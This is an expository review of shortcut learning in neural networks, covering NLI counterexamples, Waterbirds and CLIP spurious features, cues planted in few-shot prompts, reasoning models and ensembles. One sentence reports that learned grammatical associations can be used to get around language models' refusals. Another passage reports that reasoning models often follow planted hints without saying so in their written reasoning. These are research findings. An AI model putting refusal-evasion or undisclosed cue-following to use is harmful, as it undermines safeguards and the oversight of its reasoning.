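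Tu and colleagues counted 727 counterexamples to the overlap rule in MNLI, which are non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by a stricter definition.) They then removed non-entailed pairs from the data, starting with those with the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the model trained from random weights. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. The large RoBERTa scored slightly better than the other pretrained models.

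The result supports the second explanation. BERT had learned a good deal about grammar in pretraining, but without counterexamples in the task data it did not use that knowledge to reject the overlap rule. Since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, the networks probably also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

The pattern of gains also fits this account. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the general overlap rule, not the narrower subsequence and constituent rules. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the overlap part of HANS, 70.0% on the constituent part and 63.9% on the subsequence part.

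The Quora data also contain 247 counterexamples, but these were not enough. When Tu and colleagues trained the models on 11,990 examples from each shifted test, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are about twice as long. The number of counterexamples a pretrained network needs therefore depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

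Training on several related datasets at once raised the base-sized BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Without the counterexamples in the Quora data, the gain shrank to about 2 points. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI, one of the added datasets, lowered accuracy no more than removing random pairs. The extra data seem to have helped mainly by making the network better at learning from the counterexamples in the Quora data.

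### Features that a network has but does not use

A network that fails on conflicting examples may lack the core feature, or it may have the feature and give it too little weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities with a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. They train a network in the usual way.
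2. They discard its last layer, which turns the internal features into an answer, and freeze the rest.
3. They fit a new linear layer on held-out images with equal numbers from every group, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.

Worst-group accuracy after the third step measures how well the core feature can be decoded. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, standard training gave 68.8%, and retraining the last layer raised this to 91.1%. A network trained to minimize the loss on its worst group scored 90.6%, and retraining its last layer left it at about 90%. The specialized training had mostly improved the last layer rather than the features. The features from standard training were already good enough to distinguish the birds, but the last layer relied too heavily on the background.

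Many of these features came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k and trained only a new last layer for Waterbirds, using balanced images, half of them conflicting examples. The network reached 88.2%, and fine-tuning the whole network before training the new layer raised this to 92.9%. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because pretraining can supply the core feature and conflicting examples can train the network to use it.

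Networks with better pretraining do not necessarily use the core feature more after ordinary fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where 94% of the blond people are women. No model scored above 51% in the worst group before they retrained the last layer, and the best reached 92.2% afterwards. For many models, fine-tuning made gender harder to decode from the features, so a cue can become less decodable while the network still relies on it.

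Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a lead on Waterbirds, but a convolutional network in this study nearly matched their best score. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on the same collection (also called ImageNet-22k) and then on ImageNet-1k, scored 88.9% in the worst group without any retraining of the last layer. The best transformer in the study by Ghosal and colleagues scored 89.3%. The comparison isn't equal, because ConvNeXt Large is more than twice the size of that transformer.

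### Overlap between pretraining and test images

High scores on Waterbirds may overstate how much pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts in general, because ImageNet contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues note that the larger ImageNet collection includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on it reached 94.0% with only the last layer newly trained and 94.3% after full fine-tuning. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features.

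Zhang and colleagues also point out that Waterbirds takes its birds from a collection that shares images with ImageNet-1k. A pretrained network may therefore have seen some of the test birds on their original backgrounds, labeled by species. Those birds are easier to recognize than unfamiliar ones when pasted onto a new background.

Overlap with test images does not explain all the gains from large-scale pretraining. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed from CLIP's training data every image that resembled shifted versions of ImageNet more closely than ImageNet's own images do. CLIP models trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and still did far better on these shifted tests than ImageNet-trained networks with similar accuracy on the standard ImageNet test. The experiment did not cover Waterbirds, where the overlap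 is more direct.

Networks without pretraining do badly on Waterbirds. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive even after they retrained its last layer. Zhang and colleagues skipped pretraining in one experiment because overlap with the pretraining data would have invalidated their privacy guarantees, and their networks also failed to learn features that generalize. However, they added noise during training for privacy, which makes learning harder. Waterbirds is also small, so a network that starts from random weights may fail because it has too few training images. On CelebA, which is far larger, the gap between networks with and without pretraining was much smaller.

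### Which failures pretraining can repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps when a model fails because the new data contains something absent from the training data, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs. They argue that it does not help when the new data contains only familiar things in different proportions, as when cats that were mostly indoors in training appear mostly outdoors. Shortcuts usually involve this second kind of failure.

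Their theoretical argument concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier. If gradient descent starts from weights w₀, it ends at

w = w_data + (the part of w₀ in directions along which the training inputs do not vary)

where w_data depends only on the training set. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. Let the weights be u for the bird and v for the background. If the two numbers agree in every training image and match the label 95% of the time, training fixes the sum u + v at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. It never changes the difference u − v, which is exactly the classifier's score for a waterbird on land:

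| Difference u − v before training | Probability of "waterbird" for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (pretraining favoured the bird) | 82% |
| 0 (no preference) | 50% |
| −1.5 (pretraining favoured the background) | 18% |

Once the training set includes conflicting examples, the two numbers vary separately, training fixes both weights, and the starting point no longer matters.

This seems to contradict the results on text, where pretraining helped only when counterexamples were present. But the linear classifier receives the bird and the background as ready-made inputs, while a deep network has to extract them. A pretrained network that already has a feature for the bird can learn to use it from a few conflicting examples, while an untrained one may just memorize those examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as a form of generalizing to unfamiliar inputs, so they consider it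 consistent with their rule. The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which cross-entropy lacks when a network can fit every training example perfectly.

To test the rule on deep networks, they compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, using a measure that allows for differences in ordinary accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the trend among models trained from scratch predicts

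Researchers altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the shifts introduced no new kinds of image: in one, a colour tint that had matched the class in training no longer did, and in the other, the classes appeared in different proportions. The remaining two introduced unfamiliar tints or upside-down images. Pretrained vision transformers had almost no effective robustness to the first two shifts and a substantial amount to the other two. The tint that stopped matching the class is the closest of the four to a shortcut, and pretraining did not help with it, even when the researchers varied how strongly the tint was linked to the class.

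The same team found a practical use for pretraining in a task with a strong shortcut. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on all of CelebA to recognize blond hair gave little effective robustness. They then took 32 photographs of women, used an image editor to change each person's hair from blond to another colour or the reverse, and fine-tuned the same model on the 64 original and edited images. This model was accurate and much more robust. Networks trained from scratch on edited images needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. Changing only the hair also balances age, clothing and every other attribute, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which of them would become a shortcut.

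### Shortcuts from the pretraining data

A model can also bring shortcuts from pretraining to a new task. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports how OpenAI's CLIP did on Waterbirds:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP classified both waterbirds and landbirds more accurately on their usual backgrounds. Birds being harder to see against land can't fully explain this, because CLIP did better on landbirds when the background was land. CLIP probably learned to associate water with waterbirds from the web.

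In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test for spurious correlations in CLIP models. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept 45 classes in which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Each class has an easy group, photographed against the background where the model did best, and a hard group, photographed against the one where it did worst. The model recognized 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass.

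Choosing photographs by one model's failures exaggerates that model's drop, so the results for other CLIP models are more informative. Some of them are:

| CLIP image encoder | Pretraining data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | OpenAI | 64.3% | 45.2% | 19.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
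| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

All 21 CLIP models tested lost accuracy, whether convolutional or transformer, although they had learned from several different collections.

Two later papers question how much of the drop comes from the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, blocked groups of image patches one at a time to see which a CLIP model depended on. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share they attribute to the background was almost the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Their method may miss some of the background's influence,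 since a model could rely mainly on the animal and still use the background to choose between two similar species.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that isolating the object from its surroundings left the gap between the groups nearly unchanged in two large CLIP models, at about 10 points in one and 6 in the other. The hard photographs must therefore also be harder in other ways, such as the animal's pose or distance.

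To control for such differences, Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place the object from each of 1,650 ImageNet photographs in 20 scenes. A CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. Some classes lost more than 50 points and others almost nothing. Editing flaws may account for part of the loss, but they alone would be unlikely to affect the classes so unevenly.

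### Larger models and larger datasets

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models rely less on backgrounds, while more pretraining data alone makes little difference. In the table, training on five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by only one or two points. Moving from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14 halved it, as did replacing LAION with the more carefully filtered DataComp for ViT-L/14.

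The benefit of size looks smaller when measured by error rates. The ViT-B/16 trained on two billion images was wrong on 26.8% of the easy photographs and 46.8% of the hard ones, about 1.7 times as many. The ViT-bigG/14 was wrong on 12.4% and 23.0%, about 1.9 times as many. Larger models make fewer errors in both groups, but an unusual background still nearly doubles the error rate, so scale reduces the harm a shortcut does without clearly removing the shortcut.

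Large-scale pretraining can also introduce different weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) reports over 220 failures found by searching for cues inside CLIP models. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling a true class from images that only contain its usual cue, and larger versions did better still. But CLIP was worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when an image contained misleading text. Training on a fixed list of labels doesn't require a classifier to read text in pictures, whereas CLIP learned from images with captions.

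ImageNet-trained models lost less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, although CLIP models usually do better on shifted versions of ImageNet. The failures of CLIP models shaped CounterAnimal, and the failures of ImageNet-trained models shaped the shifted versions of ImageNet. Each test therefore favours the other kind of model, so neither result shows which kind of pretraining produces fewer shortcuts. The two results together suggest that training on web images replaces some of ImageNet's shortcuts with shortcuts found in web images.

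Some shortcuts remain in pretrained models. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), covering the background regions associated with the loggerhead turtle with noise lowered accuracy on that class by 74 points for a ResNet-50, 35 for an EfficientNet, 31 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images and 54 for a CLIP model with the same type of transformer. This is a single class, chosen to illustrate the effect.

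*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares the accuracy of 89 models on images where a class's usual spurious cues are strong and images where they are weak. The gap varied greatly between classes, but models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This may be partly because some classes are hard for any model to recognize without their usual surroundings.

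The same study found that CLIP became much less robust after the researchers trained a new last layer on ImageNet, even though the image encoder did not change. Training this layer on ImageNet's biased images gave CLIP some of that dataset's shortcuts, whereas retraining the last layer on balanced images had let Waterbirds networks use what they had learned about the birds.

Bykov and colleagues warn that networks fine-tuned from ImageNet models may inherit their response to watermarks. Invisible traces of cameras and compression can spread in the same way. Stojnić and colleagues tried to remove such traces from the features of trained models, including CLIP, SigLIP and the self-supervised DINO and DINOv2, without retraining them. They added one linear layer after the frozen network and trained it to keep the features close to the originals while preventing a classifier from identifying each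 image's compression setting. This consistently made the compression setting harder to identify from the features and reduced its effect on predictions about content. DINOv2 was already among the least sensitive models. Learning without labels is unlikely to be the whole reason, because DINOv2's training also includes the random blurring and colour changes that had reduced the ResNet-50's sensitivity.

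## Shortcuts picked up from examples in a prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a large language model can also take on a new task with its weights fixed. In this method, called in-context learning, someone writes a few labelled examples into the prompt and adds a new input, and the model continues the text with a label. With examples E and a new input x, the answer is

f(x) = the label y for which p(y | E, x) is highest

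where p is the probability that the model gives to each continuation. The model computes no gradients while it reads the prompt, so gradient starvation can't explain any shortcut it uses. Which rule it follows depends on the examples and on what it learned in training.

A few examples nearly always fit more than one rule. Take a prompt with four film reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny movie! | positive |
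| Dull from start to finish. | negative |
| The best movie I have seen this year! | positive |
| I wanted my money back. | negative |

The intended rule is sentiment, but three other rules explain the labels equally well. They give different answers to a fifth review:

| Rule | If the fifth review is "A dreadful movie!" | If it is "I loved every minute." |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | negative | positive |
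| Contains the word "movie" | positive | negative |
| Ends with an exclamation mark | positive | negative |
| Labels alternate | positive | positive |

If the positive reviews were also in Shakespearean English, the rule could instead be about style. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses even simpler cases, such as two identical symbols becoming four, where the rule could be to add two or to double.

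### Planting a cue among the examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted such cues deliberately. They wrote four-example prompts for six models, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four sizes of Meta's OPT. In every example with one particular label, they added either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut" at the end of the text. They then added the same cue to test texts with the other label, which made them conflicting examples. Averaging their results over three collections of reviews gives:

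| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Loss with the word (points) | Loss with the sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, base | 51.1% | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2, large | 62.3% | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 87.8% | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 85.3% | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 90.0% | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 93.3% | 20.2 | 33.2 |

When the examples didn't link the cue to a label, adding it to the test texts alone changed accuracy by less than four points, and adding it to the prompt alone usually changed accuracy by less than five. The losses must therefore come mainly from that link.

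Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on planted cues more, but the evidence is uneven. GPT-2 base scored about 51% on ordinary reviews, so it had hardly learned the task from the examples, and comparing it with the large version reveals little about shortcuts. Among the OPT models, the largest lost the most accuracy in six of eight comparisons (two cues on each of four datasets, including one of offensive language). But the three smaller models show no steady trend, and the average loss with the sentence cue is similar at every size. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, also started from a higher accuracy, and it still scored about 60% with the sentence cue, slightly more than the others.

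The trend reversed in a different task, where the models had to pick out a film director's name from a question. The examples had a marker on both sides of the director's name, but the test questions had it around an actor's name. When the marker was a word, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model lost 15.6 points and the 13-billion-parameter model lost 6.6.

In further experiments, a cue was most harmful at the end of the text and least harmful at a random position. Repeating the cue word up to eight times increased the loss, as expected if availability matters in a prompt as it does in training. Biblical or Shakespearean English also worked as a cue, which makes the problem more realistic, since all the examples of one label could easily come from the same writer.

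Adding examples to the prompt generally reduced the loss, but choosing the examples that gave the best ordinary accuracy did not. In prompts with eight examples, a cue that appeared in only one did more damage than a cue that appeared in four, whereas a learner that weighed evidence by its amount would be hurt more by the cue in four.

### Choosing between two valid features

Tang and colleagues chose cues that have nothing to do with the task. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, instead asked which of two ordinary features a model prefers when both fit every example. Each prompt had 16 examples with the labels 0 and 1 and no instructions, so the model had to guess what the labels meant. The researchers then tested it on 1,200 texts on which the two features disagree. For a feature h, they calculated

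accuracy on h = (test texts where the model's answer equals h) / (all test texts)

The two features' accuracies add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference. They tested two versions of GPT-3, the base model and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The table gives the share of answers that followed the first feature in each pair:

| Competing features | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
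|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment or length of the review | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment or subject (films or restaurants) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment or word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment or genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Answer to a question or word overlap with the passage | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Toxicity of a comment or gender mentioned in it | 47.9% | 45.9% |

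The base model and the instruction-tuned model both almost ignored punctuation and length when sentiment was available. When the same kind of prompt used pairs of sentences, the base model mostly followed word overlap or genre, while the instruction-tuned model mostly followed entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had exposed the second model to similar tasks. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

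The models' strong preferences were hard to change. When the researchers replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones in which only the punctuation mark predicted the label, the instruction-tuned model followed punctuation on 2.0% of the test texts, up from 0.9%, and the base model on 26.9%, up from 1.7%. When only the subject of the review predicted the label in the replacement examples, the instruction-tuned model's use of it rose from 7.6% to 99.3%. Examples that rule out a shortcut therefore work only if the model can readily pick up the alternative. Adding an explanation to each example, such as "the review ends with an exclamation mark", raised the instruction-tuned model's use of punctuation to about half of the test texts.

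This may conflict less than it seems to with the finding that models are "lazy learners", even though punctuation is a very shallow cue. The OPT models kept an average accuracy of 73% to 81% on reviews with the planted word, so they also mostly followed sentiment. The planted sentence had a far larger effect, but it was identical in every marked example and much more conspicuous than a punctuation mark. Model size could also contribute to the difference, because GPT-3 is larger than any model Tang and colleagues tested.

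### Preferences that the examples did not supply

A cue that comes from the prompt should lose its effect when the examples change, while a preference in the weights should persist with other examples or none. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) mostly tested preferences in the weights. It gave eight models natural-language inference problems that contain shortcuts, including the three word-overlap rules from HANS. The models answered directly or after writing out their reasoning, with either no examples or three random ones from MNLI.

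The table averages accuracy over the counterexamples to the three rules:

| Model | Maker | Direct, no examples | Direct, three examples | With reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI | 61% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini-Pro | Google | 65% | 53% | 70% |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 7 billion | Meta | 37% | 56% | 41% |
| LLaMA2-Chat, 13 billion | Meta | 16% | 24% | 58% |
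| LLaMA2-Chat, 70 billion | Meta | 43% | 3% | 47% |
| ChatGLM3, 6 billion | Zhipu AI | 27% | 0% | 28% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral | 82% | 63% | 72% |

Three examples in the prompt led the largest LLaMA2 model to label nearly every counterexample an entailment. The model still scored 58% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where answering "entailment" every time would score about a third, so a preference for that label alone doesn't explain the result. ChatGLM3 scored only 36% on the ordinary pairs, so its 0% on the counterexamples may only reflect giving the same answer every time.

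The examples in the prompt are unlikely to have taught the overlap rule. Pairs with complete overlap make up about 0.6% of MNLI, so a prompt with three random pairs would include one about 2% of the time. The examples could have taught a weaker link through partial overlap, but more probably they strengthened a tendency the model already had from training, perhaps by making the task look more like MNLI.

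Yuan and colleagues report that larger LLaMA2 models rely on shortcuts more when they answer directly. With three examples, accuracy on the counterexamples falls with model size, from 56% to 24% to 3%, but without examples the middle model does worst. The smallest model's 56% is less impressive than it looks, since it scored only 40% on ordinary pairs, and random guessing among the three labels would be right on two thirds of the counterexamples.

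With no examples in the prompt, writing out the reasoning improved the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 by 41 points, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral did somewhat worse. With three examples that included worked reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 rose from 3% to 53%, which suggests that it could recognize many of the counterexamples but didn't when it answered directly.

The suite also adds irrelevant text to test whether it changes the answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54% when the hypothesis ended with a phrase such as "and green is not red", and it answered "contradiction" more often. This is consistent with the link between negation and contradiction in the inference datasets. Changing the premise to biblical English lowered its accuracy to 70%, but that is weaker evidence of a shortcut because the change may have made the sentences harder to understand.

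Models can also learn less obvious links in training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate grammatical patterns with particular subject areas, and that these associations can be used to get around the models' refusals. The paper describes its results on GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because the researchers could not confirm that these models were trained on the instruction dataset they studied. Changing the examples in a prompt may not remove such a link.

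### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This could help them reject a shortcut, but it also gives them more opportunity to find reasons for using one.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek to predict students' grades from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours correlated most strongly with the actual grades (0.73). Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study hours closely when it answered immediately, but shifted towards sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini also became less accurate with more reasoning, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend.

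With eight or 16 real examples in the prompt, all the models became more accurate, and Claude Opus 4's predictions stayed closer to study hours no matter how long it reasoned. Examples can therefore correct a mistaken preference as well as introduce a cue. The random samples of real students probably helped because they contained the true pattern and no competing planted cue.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in prompts. In one prompt, a black square marked the correct option in each of several easy multiple-choice questions, then marked an option that might be wrong in the final question. Other prompts included either an example with a wrong answer or a professor's opinion. The three reasoning models they tested, from Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek, switched to the suggested answer around 10% to 30% of the time across the cues,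 although some resisted particular cues. Without a cue, answers changed about 1% to 5% of the time because of random variation and small differences in wording.

It is debatable whether following the square is a shortcut or the intended rule, because the task could be to answer correctly or to continue the pattern. In one response, Google's model calculated that option A was correct but chose the marked option because it took the examples as an instruction from the user.

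When the square changed an answer, Alibaba's model described that influence in its written reasoning 17% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 25% and Google's model 35%. The best model without this kind of training did so 3% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning would still miss most of these cases. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of the responses that the hints influenced, compared with 39% in an earlier study. It attributes the gap to its more explicit hints, its looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

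*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests the square and wrong-example cues on versions of Gemma and Llama. It reports that both often answer every example in the prompt before the final question, which can cause scoring errors. A program that reads only the first line then scores the answer to the first example instead of the answer to the final question.

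Worked examples in a prompt can mislead a model when they share wording with the question. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models copy steps, and sometimes conclusions, from such examples. In its illustration, a worked example about forming two numbers from the digits 1 to 8 divides the digits into groups that each add up to about 18. The model then assumes the same sum in a question about divisibility by 22. The copied step is correct if the number uses each digit once, because divisibility by 11 then requires the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to add up to 18 each. The illustration therefore shows unjustified copying but not a wrong result.

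### Whether different models follow the same cue

Models from different makers often share a weakness, but to different degrees. Without examples in the prompt, six of the eight models in the inference tests did worst on counterexamples to the constituent rule, while GPT-4 and Mistral did worst on counterexamples to the subsequence rule. This agreement may come partly from the difficulty of the sentences, since a model can misread a complicated premise without following any rule.

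The reasoning models differ more. When Gema and colleagues added irrelevant calculations to trivial counting questions, Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while o3 was more stable. But o3 did poorly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as one that gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and asks how many rooms there are. Its accuracy rose when added distractions made the puzzle harder to recognize. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also tried to apply the puzzles' complicated solutions to these questions, so the familiar framing misled models from three companies.

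Nearly all these models are transformers that learned from large and probably overlapping collections of web text. If they follow the same cue, the cause could be the architecture, the text or the cue itself, and comparing the models can't show which. Their differences are more informative. The two GPT-3 models had opposite preferences on entailment and word overlap, so training can reverse a preference within the same architecture family.

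Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, would allow a better test. It compresses text into a state of fixed size as it reads, whereas a transformer's attention can access every earlier word. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) compared the two on artificial in-context tasks. Transformers were better at retrieving stored items. Mamba layers helped with sparse parity, which is difficult for transformers. In that task, the label depends on whether a few hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. A rule in the prompt can therefore be much easier for one architecture to learn than for another.

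*Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) found that Mamba tends to take information from particular positions in the context, and to find it using word sequences that were frequent in training. The paper attributes this partly to the limited size of the state. But a transformer can also depend on position, since cues had a stronger effect at the end of a text. Neither Mamba study planted a cue among labelled examples, so these studies don't show whether Mamba would follow the same misleading word or sentence as OPT. A direct test would train both architectures on the same text, then give them the same prompts.

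## Shared shortcuts in ensembles and in AI systems that check each other

Developers often have several models vote in an ensemble, or have one model check another's answers. Both practices help only to the extent that the models fail on different cases, so a shared shortcut makes both less effective.

### Why a vote needs different errors

Suppose that n models are each wrong with probability p, and that r is the correlation between the errors of any two. (For equally accurate models, r equals the error consistency kappa.) The share of models that are wrong then varies from case to case with variance

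p(1 − p) · [1/n + (1 − 1/n) · r]

If the models' errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance of the share that are wrong shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With enough models, that share stays close to p on every case, so the majority is nearly always right as long as p is below one half. If r is above 0, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)r, because on some cases most of the models fail together.

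A shortcut that several models share can make their errors correlated. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the shortcut holds in 95% of cases, and each model is right on 97% of those cases but on only 35% of the rest. The models' errors are independent within each group. A single model is right on 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 93.9% of all cases.

| Models voting | All cases | Shortcut holds | Shortcut fails |
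|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 97.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 99.7% | 28.2% |
| 5 | 96.2% | almost 100% | 23.5% |
| 11 | 95.7% | almost 100% | 14.9% |
| Very many | 95.0% | 100% | 0% |

Having three models vote instead of using one raises overall accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%, but lowers accuracy where the shortcut fails. Voting strengthens whichever answer most of the models lean towards, and in those cases that answer is wrong. An ordinary test would show only the overall gain. With 11 models, overall accuracy is already falling, and a very large ensemble simply follows the shortcut.

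The correlation r in this example is 0.32. By the formula, averaging three such models reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and averaging more of them can never reduce it more than averaging about 3.1 independent ones would. Three models with 93.9% accuracy and independent errors would reach 98.9% by voting.

Adding a less accurate model to an ensemble can help more than adding another copy of a good one. If one of the three models is replaced by one that ignores the shortcut and is right 85% of the time whether or not the shortcut holds, the vote is right on 96.6% of all cases and 51% of those where the shortcut fails. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) examines the general problem of choosing language models for an ensemble. The most accurate models form the best ensemble of a given size if their errors are independent, but if the errors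 are correlated, adding models eventually stops reducing the uncertainty that comes from shared difficulty.

### Mixing architectures, training methods and datasets

The most obvious way to get different errors is to combine different kinds of model. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers with a standard ResNet-50. For each pair, they measured the share of ImageNet test images that exactly one model classified correctly. They limited most comparisons to models that were 74% to 78% accurate, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result.

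Models disagreed least when only their random starting weights differed. Disagreement rose with changes to the training settings, then the architecture, then the training objective, and was highest when the models had learned from different datasets. These differences overlap, because a new architecture usually needs new settings, and the models that disagreed most with the ResNet-50 tended to differ from it in both objective and dataset.

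The gains from combining models followed the same order. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN, which learned from images with text, scored 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. Adding CLIP, which scored only 63.3%, still raised a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.7%. CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature, and each tended to be more confident on images that only it classified correctly. Models that differed only in architecture also specialized somewhat, but not in particular groups of classes.

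These results come from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether two models with different errors also respond differently to a misleading background or watermark. CLIP models, for example, also lose accuracy on animals in unusual surroundings. A developer who wants protection from a particular shortcut has to measure how often the models disagree on examples where that shortcut conflicts with the correct label.

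### Training models to disagree

Researchers have also tried to make models use different features of the same data. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a collection of small classifiers together and penalize them for being sensitive to the same inputs. For each classifier, they calculate the input gradient, which records how much its top score would change with a small change in each input feature. The training objective is

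sum of the classification losses + λ · Σ (gradient of model i · gradient of model j)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of models and all training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product is large when two models respond to the same features in the same way.

They tested this on images made of four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each part predicted the label. Each test then left only one part informative, and guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection.

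| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models, penalty for similarity | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models, penalty for similarity | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Training with only that part informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit, so a vote among them would not have improved results on the other three tests. With the penalty, different models specialized in different parts.

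The gains were smaller on real photographs. In one dataset, the task is to recognize an activity such as climbing, and the activity's usual setting changes in the test. The penalty raised the accuracy of an ensemble of 64 models from 63.1% to 66.1%, and that of the best single model from 64.9% to 67.1%. With spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed, the best model reached 67.0%. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the ensemble's accuracy rose only from 82.0% to 82.5%.

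The figures for the best model also apply only if a developer can identify that model, and Teney and colleagues chose it by its accuracy on the shifted test. They argue that a developer can't tell from the training data alone which pattern is intended, and so needs outside information, such as a few labelled examples from changed conditions. With their method, the developer doesn't need this information until after training.

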